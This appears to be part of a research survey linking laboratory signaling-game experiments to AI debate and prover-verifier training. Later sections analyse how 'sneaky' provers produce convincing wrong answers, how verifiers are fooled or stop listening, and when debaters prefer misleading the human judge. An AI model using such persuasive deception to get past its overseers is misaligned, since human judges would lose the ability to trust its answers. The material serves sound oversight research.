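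Other groups could choose a safe act that paid both players 400 points in either state. Adding the safe act made no difference when a correct act paid both players 700. The researchers then cut the sender's payoff from a correct act to 200, so that senders preferred the safe act to being understood, but some groups still developed a perfect code. Pooling prevailed when senders had this preference and the separating equilibrium also had a small basin of attraction. The basin's size depends on the receiver's payoffs: a receiver who gets 700 for a correct act does better acting on a message than playing safe once the message is right more than 57% of the time, while one who gets 500 needs it to be right more than 80% of the time.

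### Unequal probabilities and a third state

In *David Lewis in the Lab* (2014), Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues tested the predictions about pooling with 240 students in 20 sessions. Each session again had six senders and six receivers, matched at random, and each game lasted 60 rounds. Players saw only what happened in their own pair, and nobody told them how likely each state was.

| Game | Groups | Reached or came close to a signaling system | Did not |
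|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely states | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Two states, 70% and 30% | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Two states, 90% and 10% | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Three equally likely states | 10 | 3 | 7 |

With two equally likely states, most players followed a common code by round 30, but a few never adopted it. One sender kept sending the same signal in both states although all the receivers were reading the signals correctly.

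Pooling appeared when the probabilities were unequal, and more often when they were more unequal, as theory predicts. In the group that failed at 70%, receivers always chose the act for the more likely state, and senders used both signals in both states. Only one of the four failures at 90% was a clear case of pooling. In two others, receivers mostly chose the act for the more likely state, whatever the signal. In the fourth, receivers read both signals correctly, but when the rare state occurred, senders sent the signal for it only a quarter of the time.

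The results at 90% rest on little evidence. Each sender saw the rare state only about six times in 60 rounds, and all the senders in a group combined saw it about six times in the last ten rounds. The players also had little financial reason to learn. Bruner and colleagues paid $4 for a success and $1 for a failure in two randomly chosen rounds. Going from pooling to perfect signaling would therefore have raised a player's expected earnings by only 60 cents. Some of these groups might have found a code with more time.

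When one state is rare, people communicate better if the signals themselves differ. In an experiment by De Jaegher, Rosenkranz and Weitzel, described in the 2017 survey, senders could send a single message or stay silent, and each pair played together for 20 rounds. When sending the message slightly lowered the sender's payoff, most play followed the efficient code, in which the message stands for the rare state and silence for the common one. This code was also the usual outcome when the message was free, though less consistently.

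With three states, theory predicts that some groups will get stuck in partial pooling, but none of the ten groups did. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because all ten would avoid partial pooling 62% of the time if it attracted 4.7% of groups, as in the simulations of the replicator dynamics, and 36% of the time at the 9.6% failure rate of Barrett's urn learners. The seven groups without a signaling system also hadn't settled on anything else. Every three-state group did at least as well in its last ten rounds as in its first ten, and most were still improving when the session ended.

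### Which learning rule people follow

People learn much faster than urn learners. Bruner and colleagues simulated groups of 12 urn learners under the conditions of their experiment. The simulated groups needed an average of 6,789 rounds to reach 95% of the maximum payoff with two equally likely states, and 43,993 rounds with three. Unequal probabilities were harder for the urn learners than a third state, whereas the third state was harder for people. Bruner and colleagues suggest that people expect signals to mean something because they already use language, and that this expectation helps most when there are few possible codes. The success of human groups within 60 rounds therefore doesn't confirm the theorems about urn learners, which describe the long-run limit of a much slower process.

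*Learning in Sender-Receiver Games* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 1998) fitted two learning rules to the second stage of the 1998 experiment. The first is reinforcement with forgetting. Each time a state came up, a sender's tendency to choose a message changed according to

new tendency = φ₀ × old tendency + φ₁ × reward,

where the reward counts only for the message just sent. With φ₀ = φ₁ = 1, this is Roth-Erev reinforcement. The second rule is the same except that it uses the average reward of all senders who chose that message, so it requires more information.

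Both rules explained about 80% of the variation in messages. A formal test favored reinforcement in three groups, none of which had a record of other people's play. It favored the other rule in three groups, two of which played the same game with such a record. In the remaining nine groups, it accepted both rules or rejected both. Behavior usually converged within five to seven rounds, after which almost any learning rule will fit, but leaving out the later rounds didn't show that either rule was better.

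The evidence for forgetting was clearer. Plain reinforcement without forgetting failed the statistical test in 14 of the 15 groups. In the three groups that played the basic game with a record, φ₀ was between 0.38 and 0.51, so players discounted about half or more of their earlier experience each time a state came up again. In simulations, moderate forgetting helped urn learners escape partial pooling, so people may get stuck there less often than the theorems about plain reinforcement suggest.

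*How signaling conventions are established* (Cochran and Barrett, 2020) reports newer experiments in which people played games with exactly enough signals, too many or too few. Their behavior mostly resembled an even simpler rule, "win-stay/lose-shift with inertia", in which a player repeats a choice that worked but doesn't always change one that failed. This is close to the rule that Barrett and Zollman proved will always find a signaling system. Inertia could also protect an established code, because a single accidental error wouldn't necessarily make anyone change strategy.

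### When interests partly conflict

In *Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest* (2001), Blume, DeJong and colleagues studied games with three states and five acts. Groups of six senders and six receivers first played a common-interest game for 20 rounds, then a game with some conflict for 40. Players were matched at random and saw a record of past states and messages. The messages were either meaningless or the numbers 1 to 5, which matched the labels of the acts and so could serve as requests.

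The researchers predicted that messages would sort the sender's types into groups as finely as possible, provided that every type prefers the response meant for its own group to the response meant for any other group. In all three games with conflict, this implied that type 3 would separate from types 1 and 2. The data never rejected this prediction, whereas the standard criteria for selecting equilibria were only partly successful. According to the 1997 version of the paper, communication developed less often and more slowly when the messages had no prior meaning.

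In one of the games, the stable outcome wasn't an equilibrium at all. Type 1 wanted the receiver to recognize it, while type 2 preferred being mistaken for type 1 to being recognized. The survey gives a simplified version:

| Sender's type | Act for type 1 | Act for type 2 | Compromise act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Type 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The sender's payoff comes first, and the types are equally likely. In equilibrium, the receiver always chooses the compromise. But if both types ask for the act they like best and the receiver complies, type 1 gets 3 and type 2 gets 2, and neither type wants to change its request. The receiver could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by answering a request for the compromise with the act for type 2. Type 2 would then start to imitate type 1, and communication would break down.

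When the messages had prior meanings, type 1 always got its best payoff in the last five of the experiment's 40 rounds. Type 2 sometimes imitated type 1 but often revealed itself by asking for its favorite act. Some receivers in these games kept following requests against their own interests, which the researchers called "sucker behavior", even though they had 40 rounds in which to learn.

People also share more information than theory predicts in versions of the Crawford-Sobel game, where the sender wants the receiver to choose a somewhat higher number than the receiver would prefer. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji matched four senders and four receivers at random for 12 rounds and found that messages conveyed more information when interests were closer. Cai and Wang later tested interests so far apart that messages carry no information in any equilibrium. Senders were still more truthful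 and receivers more trusting than in equilibrium, although average payoffs stayed close to the equilibrium level.

In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) found that the vast majority of truthful messages were best responses to what senders believed about their opponents, so the excess honesty need not come from a dislike of lying. A sender who expects to be taken literally may have good reason to tell the truth, and this is more likely when the bias is small. When Minozzi and Woon (2024) let people write in ordinary language instead of choosing from a limited set of messages, senders still exaggerated, and their messages still conveyed more information than equilibrium theory predicts.

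A shared language can also reduce what people reveal. In *Meaning and credibility in the lab* (2018), a new message acquired a meaning during play and disrupted an equilibrium in which senders had revealed everything.

### When signals have costs

Hybrid equilibria had larger basins than honest ones in most of the simulated games with costly signals. In *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2015) tested whether people would reach such partly informative outcomes when signals cost too little to keep senders honest. The players learned to communicate partially, and the researchers published the result as *Communication without common interest* (2020). Partial communication doesn't prove that a group has reached a hybrid equilibrium, since a group that is still learning can also communicate partially.

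Researchers have also run experiments on whether people follow the tests that game theorists use to exclude implausible equilibria. In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990) built a series of games in which one equilibrium passed a stricter test than another. Players tended to choose the equilibrium that passed the stricter test, but they did not do so consistently for the most demanding tests.

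Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt, in papers published in 1992 and 1993, attributed the equilibrium a group reached to the way play developed. Their games had two pooling equilibria, only one of which passed the Intuitive Criterion. At first, senders didn't know how receivers would respond, so the two types often chose different signals. Receivers learned which type tended to send which signal and began to respond to the signals differently. The type that receivers treated worse then switched to the other type's signal, and the group pooled on that signal. By changing the payoffs, Brandts and Holt changed which signal each type chose at first, and could lead groups to the equilibrium that the Intuitive Criterion rejects. These players had far fewer rounds in which to try different signals than the patient senders in Fudenberg and He's theorems, so early impressions were more likely to last.

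Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997) found a similar path in a game about market entry. An established firm knew whether its costs were high or low and chose how much to produce. A competitor saw the quantity and decided whether to enter. Most firms began with the quantity that would have been best if nobody had been watching. This quantity was higher for low-cost firms, so competitors learned to enter when production was low. High-cost firms responded by producing as much as low-cost ones. If competitors preferred to stay out when they couldn't tell the types apart, this pooling lasted. Otherwise, competitors began to enter again, and low-cost firms raised production to a level that high-cost firms couldn't profitably match. A model in which players gradually adjust their beliefs to past play described this sequence well.

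### Risk and payoff dominance

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) tested stag hunts in groups of eight, with random matching for 75 rounds. In all their games, joint cooperation paid 45 each, a player who cooperated alone got nothing, and cooperation was the better choice only if the partner cooperated more than 80% of the time. Joint safety was therefore risk-dominant. The games differed in how much a player lost by choosing the worse action. In one version, the safe action paid 35 against a cooperator and 40 against a player who also played safe. In another, these payoffs were 42 and 12. If 70% of the others cooperated, a cooperator earned on average 5 points less per round than a player who played safe in the first version, but only 1.5 points less in the second.

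Groups moved to the safe equilibrium more often and more quickly when the payoff difference was larger. This agrees with gradient learning, where larger payoff differences produce faster changes. Risk dominance alone doesn't predict the result as clearly, because all the games had the same threshold. The experiment's 75 rounds are too few to show what rare mistakes would do in the very long run.

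Free messages usually help people reach the better equilibrium. *Experimental Evidence on Forward Induction* reports that in earlier stag hunt experiments, players struggled to reach the efficient outcome without communication, but reached it regularly when they had to exchange free messages first. When messages were optional and cost even a little, players sent far fewer of them, yet groups could still cooperate about as often. One explanation is that when a partner could have paid to send a message but didn't, players take this as a sign that the partner already expects cooperation.

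## Applying the results to debate and prover-verifier training

### What corresponds to what

The initial strategies, random variation and state probabilities in the models each have a rough counterpart in training.

The initial strategies correspond to the pretrained model. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from it. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) analyzes this penalty for a simple model that stores a separate score for each kind of response. Training maximizes the average of

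success rate − β ln(π/π₀),

where π is the response's current probability, π₀ is its probability in the pretrained model, and β is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, π is proportional to π₀ × exp(success rate/β). Suppose a pretrained prover uses one kind of argument 1% of the time, and this argument succeeds 50 percentage points more often than the others. With β = 0.1 the prover ends up using it 60% of the time, but with β = 0.5 only 3%.

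*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies GRPO, a method for training language models on tasks with checkable answers. Under mild assumptions, the success rate approaches a level that depends on the pretrained model and is higher than that model's own success rate. Both analyses assume a fixed reward rule, so neither covers a judge that is still learning.

Mutation has two counterparts in training, sampling noise and an entropy bonus. Sampling noise resembles chance in a small population and can't bring back a response the model never samples. An entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for random behavior, pushes all responses toward equal probability, as mutation does. The penalty for moving away from the pretrained model instead pushes responses toward the probabilities that model gave them.

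This difference matters once a judge ignores the messages it receives. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* explains that uniform mutation then leaves senders using both signals equally often. A penalized prover would instead return to its pretrained behavior. If that behavior includes arguing differently for correct and wrong answers, the judge may do better by using the arguments again.

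The state probabilities correspond to the mix of correct and wrong answers. This mix shifts as the prover gets better at solving problems, but developers can also control it, for example by asking a "sneaky" prover for wrong answers.

### Where the match is weak

The prover and judge already share a language, so they don't start from random strategies. From the start, a judge will probably treat a careful derivation as better evidence than a bare assertion.

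Neural networks also generalize, whereas in the urn model, learning to use signal 1 in state 1 changes nothing in state 2. A prover that learns to show its working in algebra may start doing so in geometry. This could help it escape partial pooling, where several links have to change at once, but it could also spread a bad habit. We can't tell from the theorems which effect is stronger.

Generalization also affects beliefs about unused signals. A language model responds to an unfamiliar argument based on similar arguments it has seen, so a false suspicion of that argument may disappear without any experiments, or persist despite many.

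Finally, the judge may not learn at all.

### When the judge is fixed

When a single prover trains against a fixed judge, it learns what the judge accepts, and there is no equilibrium to select. If the judge responds to informative arguments and both get higher payoffs from correct verdicts, the prover learns the judge's code. If the prover's payoff depends only on acceptance, it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

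With two debaters whose rewards always add up to the same total, every equilibrium gives each debater the same average reward. This follows from the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. But equal rewards don't imply equal accuracy. Suppose a generator can submit a correct solution or a wrong one with an obscure flaw, and a critic can check every step or attack the solution in general terms. The entries are the generator's share of the judge's votes:

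| | Critic checks every step | Critic attacks in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong solution with an obscure flaw | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In equilibrium, the critic always checks every step, and the generator gets a reward of 0.6 whether its solution is right or wrong. Any share of its answers could therefore be right, from none to all. Since the reward doesn't determine that share, the pretrained model's tendencies might determine it.

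Learning may also fail to converge. Sahitaj and colleagues note that ordinary mirror descent and dual averaging can cycle in zero-sum games, whereas optimistic methods can converge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier analyses of debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs. These analyses guarantee only that play averaged over time approaches an equilibrium, but developers usually deploy a single version of a model, not an average over its training. A generator that keeps switching between two kinds of fallacy could look balanced on average even though every saved version relies heavily on one of them.

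Lechner and colleagues also point out that debaters have to learn what convinces the judge. In their model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges and see one verdict per question, never the true answer. In some cases, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. So zero-sum rewards remove differences in payoff between equilibria, but they can also make it harder to learn what convinces the judge.

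Even rare errors by the judge can cause many more errors by the learner. For every d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that the best deterministic learner solves with at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs k times, every learner makes on the order of dk mistakes. With d = 10, 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 rounds could therefore cause 1,000 wrong answers, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the number of mistakes can stay much closer to 100.

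### When the judge learns too

If the judge trains alongside the prover, there can again be several equilibria with different accuracy. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result. The prover and judge each get a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict. A share p ≥ 1/2 of the answers is correct. The prover sends a derivation with probability s if its answer is correct and t if it is wrong. Otherwise it sends a summary.

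The judge does best to accept answers with derivations if ps ≥ (1 − p)t, and answers with summaries if p(1 − s) ≥ (1 − p)(1 − t). With r = (1 − p)/p, both conditions hold when

rt ≤ s ≤ 1 − r + rt.

For every t, this range of s has length 1 − r. If we draw s and t uniformly, "always accept" is therefore the best reply with probability 1 − (1 − p)/p:

| Share of correct answers | Probability that "always accept" is best |
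|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 3/4 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 |

For example, suppose 80% of answers are correct, and the prover sends derivations with 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and summaries with the rest. The derivations are informative, but 60% of the answers that come with summaries are also correct, so the judge should accept those too. A judge that learns very fast will soon accept everything. The prover's choice of argument then has no effect on the verdict, so the prover has no incentive to become more informative, and accuracy stays at 80%.

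The prover also learns before the judge stops listening, so these probabilities are not the sizes of basins of attraction. In the example, the judge comes to trust derivations sooner than summaries, which briefly rewards the prover for sending derivations with correct answers and summaries with wrong ones. Suppose both players use exponential weights in each situation, and the judge starts by accepting half of all answers, regardless of the argument. The judge then stops listening only if it learns more than about 12 times as fast as the prover. If it starts by accepting 90% of answers with derivations and 10% of those with summaries, it must learn about 50 times as fast to stop listening. When the two learning speeds are closer, the players reach a perfect code from the same starting points.

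Developers can also change the judge's incentives. Skyrms notes that high stakes can make up for rarity, as when a rare signal warns of a predator. If verdicts on wrong answers count w times as much as verdicts on correct ones, r becomes w(1 − p)/p. When 80% of answers are correct, a weight of 4 brings r to 1, and the probability that "always accept" is best falls to zero. Training the judge on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers has the same effect.

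The trap is worse if the prover is rewarded for acceptance whether or not its answer is correct. A judge that accepts everything then gives the prover its best outcome, so the prover has no incentive to restart communication. But if most answers are wrong, the judge will reject by default, and a prover with a correct answer gains by distinguishing it from the wrong ones.

Sometimes a single network plays both prover and judge, so a change in how it writes may also change how it reads. Skyrms studies a loosely similar effect in a population whose members take both roles and are more likely to meet others with their own strategy. Suppose one state occurs 80% of the time, and a rare signaler meets another signaler with probability e. Signalers earn 1 with each other and an average of 0.65 with natives, while natives earn 0.8 among themselves. Signalers spread if e + 0.65(1 − e) is above 0.8,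 which requires e above 0.43, close to the roughly 0.45 that Skyrms reports. If the state occurred 90% of the time, e would have to be above 0.67.

### How much should the judge experiment?

By Hofbauer and Huttegger's threshold for the full two-state game, when 90% of answers are correct, pooling is unstable only if the judge tries different ways of reading arguments at least about 1.6 times as often as the prover tries different ways of writing them. If the judge does so twice as often, pooling is unstable whatever the share of correct answers.

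A shared language makes this easier. Hofbauer and Huttegger also analyze a smaller game in which receivers can use only one of the two codes or ignore the signals. This resembles a judge that might trust derivations but would never treat them as a sign of error. If p is above 1/2, pooling is unstable in this game when the ratio of receiver to sender mutation exceeds

1 − 2√(p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9, the threshold is 0.40, compared with 0.64 in the truncated game described earlier, where receivers can use either code. Equal rates are always enough.

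These ratios don't hold under entropy bonuses. Mutation introduces unpopular strategies at a constant rate, but under a small entropy bonus their share falls exponentially with their payoff disadvantage. A strategy that earns 0.4 less than the dominant one keeps a share of about 2.5% at a mutation rate of 0.01, but only about 0.03% with an entropy bonus of weight 0.05.

We can work out what this means for the truncated game. This calculation is also original. If both players receive an entropy bonus of weight β, one code's lead grows near the pooling equilibrium only if, approximately,

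e^(−(p − 1/2)/β) > 2β².

Pooling is therefore stable if p is above about 0.89 at β = 0.1, above 0.76 at β = 0.05 and above 0.59 at β = 0.01. So reducing an entropy bonus during training could stabilize a pooling equilibrium that was unstable earlier. With equal mutation rates, pooling is never stable in this game, however small the rates.

### Writing and checking as a stag hunt

So far, arguments and checks have not reduced either player's reward. Suppose instead that writing a checkable argument reduces the prover's reward by c, perhaps through a length penalty, and that careful checking also reduces the judge's reward by c. If the prover writes such arguments and the judge checks them, all verdicts are correct. Otherwise the judge accepts everything and is right with probability p.

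If both players make the effort, each gets 1 − c. If neither does, each gets p. A player who makes the effort alone gets p − c. Mutual effort is better for both if c is below 1 − p, but it is risk-dominant only if c is below (1 − p)/2. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.15, each player should make the effort only if the other does so more than 75% of the time. The earlier stag hunt has the same threshold and proportional payoff differences, so exact gradient learners with random starting probabilities again end in mutual effort only 12.5% of the time. Sharing rewards would again lower the threshold to 37.5%.

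A better prover can make this problem worse. At p = 0.9, the same effort is no longer worthwhile even if both players make it, because too few errors are left to catch.

The theorems about rare mistakes are less useful for predicting the outcome of training than the starting point and the learning rule. Whoever first makes the effort loses c until the other player responds, unlike the first mutant in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, who loses nothing by using a spare signal. Enough mistakes at once could overcome this loss, but the wait for them may be far longer than any training run.

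### Stackelberg equilibrium

Debate theorists want every equilibrium to give correct answers, but their definitions of equilibrium differ in how much they require of training.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns them probabilities. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last step. The estimator can spread its doubt across all the subclaims, which protects it from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

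The protocol requires stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims don't change the conclusion. A number ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to such errors. For example, if the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, because at least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion.

The main equilibrium result assumes that the prover commits first and the estimator responds, that the prover can answer the subclaims correctly, and that human judgment is right. Under these assumptions, the prover's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε in every equilibrium. The result also holds for approximate equilibria, in which neither player could gain more than α, if α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate.

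This margin is narrow. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires ε = 0.02, so α must be below about 0.00008, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1. If rewards varied between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring the average reward that precisely would take more than a million debates.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update, to approximate the required order of moves. A fast follower helps more here than in the common-interest example. If the opponent always minimizes the prover's reward, that reward is the minimum of several linear functions of the prover's mixed strategy. Any local maximum of such a function is also a global maximum, so gradual improvement can reach the best strategy. If the judge shares the prover's goal, the reward is the maximum of several linear functions, which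 can have plateaus and local maxima below the global one. The region where the judge accepts everything is one such plateau. This argument assumes that learning adjusts the probabilities of strategies directly. Training a neural network adjusts its weights instead, so the network could still get stuck.

### Dominant strategies

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a random check. The first debater, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The second, Bob, then tests whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors. If it is, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the process repeats. A human checks the last subclaim.

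If two thirds of the papers on a subject support Alice's claim, Bob can check one of the supporting papers at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error if the majority claim is false. If only 50 of 99 papers support it, a single error reverses the conclusion, so Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive to errors.

Honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither can do better by playing differently, whatever the other does. An honest Alice always wins if she can find a sufficiently stable argument and answer its subclaims. Bob's procedure catches a wrong answer with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. Because the game is zero-sum, a strategy for Alice that sometimes loses to this procedure can't be part of an equilibrium if honesty would always win. This rules out ties between honest and dishonest answers like the one in the table above.

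Li and colleagues say that training for dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable in practice than training for Stackelberg equilibria. This is plausible because Alice doesn't need to predict Bob's strategy, but they report no training experiments. The incentive can also be weak. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, one run may catch a wrong answer only 1.6% of the time, so catching it with 95% probability would take up to 191 runs. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it has only black-box access to human judgments.

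Another problem arises if Bob is a learner. Once Alice is always honest, Bob loses whatever he does, so he has no incentive to keep choosing subclaims well. He could get worse at it until Alice can gain from dishonesty again. But Bob's procedure doesn't require him to know which subclaims are false. Where practical, developers could therefore run it as a fixed program, and Alice would always have an incentive to be honest.

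### Subgame perfection

A subgame perfect equilibrium requires each player's plan to be optimal even in situations that never arise. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) uses this concept to analyze debaters who name their answers one after another and then present evidence to a human. There are two possible answers, and evidence for the true one is slightly more persuasive. Each debater mainly wants to be the one the human selects, but slightly prefers the human to be wrong.

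All the debaters give the correct answer if their number is even and the wrong answer if it is odd. With two debaters, if the first lies, the second can win outright by telling the truth, so the first tells the truth and the second does too. With three, the majority wins. If one of the first two gives the correct answer and the other gives the wrong one, the third has the same chance of being selected whichever it joins. It picks the wrong answer because it prefers that answer when its chances are equal. The first two anticipate this and also give the wrong answer.

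Subgame perfection therefore gives a definite prediction in this game, but adding one debater reverses it. The prediction also reverses if the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right and the true answer is slightly harder to support. To choose the number of debaters, a developer would have to know whether the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right or wrong, and which answer is slightly harder to support.

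Learning need not reach a subgame perfect equilibrium either. Hofbauer and Huttegger note that their one-code game has the same strategic structure as the chain-store game, in which a threat that would be irrational to carry out can keep a competitor away. Below the mutation threshold, a population can settle close to the equilibrium that depends on this threat. Trained debaters may likewise keep strategies that backward induction would rule out, because they rarely meet the situations where those strategies would do badly.

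### Conditional predictions

- If the judge is fixed and debaters are in a zero-sum game, runs that converge should have similar average rewards. Their accuracy may still differ on questions where correct and wrong answers are equally persuasive.
- If a judge learns much faster than a prover with common interests, most answers are correct and the arguments start out only weakly informative, the judge should come to accept nearly everything. Balancing the examples or slowing the judge down should make this less likely.
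- If prover and judge start from pretrained models that already link certain arguments to correctness, repeated runs should usually reach similar codes. Changing the pretrained models should matter more than changing the random seed.
- If the only equilibrium is a hybrid, the prover's honesty and the judge's trust should keep cycling under ordinary gradient methods. Optimistic updates, or smaller steps combined with damping, should reduce the cycles.
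- If Bob is a learner in Li and colleagues' protocol and Alice rarely makes mistakes, Bob's ability to catch them should decline. It should last longer if developers keep including wrong answers.

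## Experiments with trained provers and debaters

Five studies come closest to testing these predictions. Anil and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues, and Kim and Lee each trained a verifier along with the prover. Kenton and colleagues trained two debaters with a fixed judge. Guan and Hou (2026) trained both players of the prover-estimator protocol in *When Debate Fails*. None of these studies set out to find a second equilibrium, and they included too few runs to show how often training reaches each outcome.

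| Study | Starting models | Order of updates | Runs shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, image task | Small networks | Verifier and prover in turn | Best of four seeds | Verifier accepted almost no false claims |
| Kirchner and colleagues | GPT-4 family, with a much smaller verifier | Verifier, then prover, in each round | One prover-verifier pair in detail | 60% accuracy, against 80% for a prover trained only to be correct |
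| Kim and Lee | Llama 2 7B translator, Qwen2 1.5B verifier | Translator and verifier in alternate phases | One series of two rounds | 56.9% accuracy, against 57.0% for the solver alone |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class debaters, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge | Both debaters together, judge fixed | Four with a critic, three without | Peak accuracy of 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic |
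| Guan and Hou | Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters | Estimator every iteration, prover every fifth | One for each model size | No clear improvement |

A prover that gives persuasive wrong answers may have reached a dishonest equilibrium, but its training may also be unfinished, or it may be exploiting the errors of a judge that doesn't learn. To distinguish these cases, researchers can freeze either player and keep training the other. If the judge learns to reject a frozen prover's wrong answers, the two were not at an equilibrium.

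### The order of play

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the problem. Complete and sound protocols are equilibria in only three of them. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, it can choose "always answer yes" when the correct answer is yes, so it doesn't need the prover.

If the prover commits first, it does best by revealing nothing. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier answers "yes". If it reveals everything, the verifier never answers "yes" to false claims, so the loss is infinite. If it reveals nothing and half the claims are true, the verifier answers "yes" half the time, and the loss is 0.69.

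A small example shows how learning can avoid this. The prover sees a bit and wants the verifier to answer 1. It has one message it can send only when the bit is 1, another only when the bit is 0, and several neutral messages it can always send. Suppose the verifier learns much faster than the prover. When the bit is 1, the verifier is more likely to answer 1 after the 1-only message than after a neutral one, so the prover sends the 1-only message more often. The bit is then usually 0 when the prover sends a neutral message, and the verifier trusts neutral messages less. If the prover sends the 1-only message in 60% of the cases where the bit is 1, and a neutral message in all other cases, the bit is 1 for only 29% of neutral messages.

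Anil and colleagues prove that, with suitable learning rates, gradient descent reaches the honest protocol from any starting point where the prover sends each available message at least some of the time. If the prover instead accounts for the verifier's response as it learns, it ends up sending only neutral messages. Learning reaches honesty in the first case because the prover can't fake the special message. A language model can usually fake a careful derivation, so the result may not apply to language models.

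Their first experiment used this game with 16 messages and five verifier updates for each prover update. They stopped training once the verifier had learned a perfect protocol, so the experiment doesn't measure how often learning fails. They then froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimizing the messages directly. Neither attack got the verifier to accept a false claim, whereas one trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all false claims.

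In the image task, each picture contained a red or blue plus sign, and the prover always argued for blue. The verifier could see only parts of the picture, and the prover told it where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus sign or, if there was none, of a patch that looked convincing. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the published result is from its best point in the best of four runs. The fluctuations could be noise or the cycling that theory predicts when interests conflict.

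Anil and colleagues also recommend pretraining the prover to solve the problem, so that its first messages already contain some information, and updating the verifier more often than the prover. Both are meant to keep the verifier from ignoring the prover early in training. The prediction that a fast-learning judge stops using the prover's messages doesn't apply here, because true and false claims were equally common.

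*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that Hammond and Adam-Day's work on neural interactive proofs also studies when the equilibria of such games correspond to valid proof systems. The 2026 paper also describes models that Amit and colleagues trained to prove their answers to a fixed, manually specified verifier. That verifier does not learn, and it must be sound against every prover, so provers have few errors to exploit.

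### Verifiers that learn from earlier provers

Kirchner and colleagues started both models afresh each round. They first trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, drawn from the original prover and every prover trained since. They then trained a prover against this verifier with PPO, asking it to be helpful half the time and sneaky the other half. Only the collection of old solutions carried over to the next round. This resembles fictitious play, a learning rule in which players respond to their opponents' average past behavior. It may have prevented cycles, because the verifier kept training on misleading solutions from earlier provers.

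Within each round, the sneaky prover eventually found wrong solutions that convinced the verifier as much as the helpful prover's correct ones, but this took longer in later rounds. To check that the delay didn't come from using one network for both provers, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers against the saved verifiers. Some of these still succeeded until round 4 when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but when it had a hundredth, none succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the first. Retraining the verifier would not have helped if the two had been in a dishonest equilibrium. The sneaky prover was therefore exploiting errors that the verifier could not correct until the next round.

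People given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work as training went on. At least part of what made the work convincing to the verifier was therefore useful to people too, though the prover and verifier might also have developed a partly private code.

A different reward may have led to a less useful signal. The main reward penalized every solution that was less convincing than average, even if its answer fit the assigned role. When Kirchner and colleagues instead prioritized whether the answer fit the role, the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles and that the verifier learned to recognize the styles instead of the errors. If so, style became a signal of the prover's role, and a sneaky prover could fool the verifier by copying the helpful style.

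The results also depended on the relative size of the models. Training became unstable and produced weak provers when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two were equally large, provers performed well, but their solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

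Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy by having a separate model do the solving. Their translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A single prover they trained with a method like Kirchner and colleagues' reached only 22.3%, but they say the gap could also be because this prover had to write its proof without reasoning first.

Their rewards give the translator no reason to reveal doubts about the solver's answer. If the answer is wrong, a translation that is more convincing than average gets a penalty that grows with how convincing it is, but this penalty stays below 2 when four translations are compared. A less convincing translation gets a penalty of 2. So even a translator that recognizes a wrong answer does best by writing a translation that is only slightly more convincing than average.

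Verifiers seem to need some adversarial examples. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* applies this idea to a model that searches for evidence and another that answers questions using that evidence.

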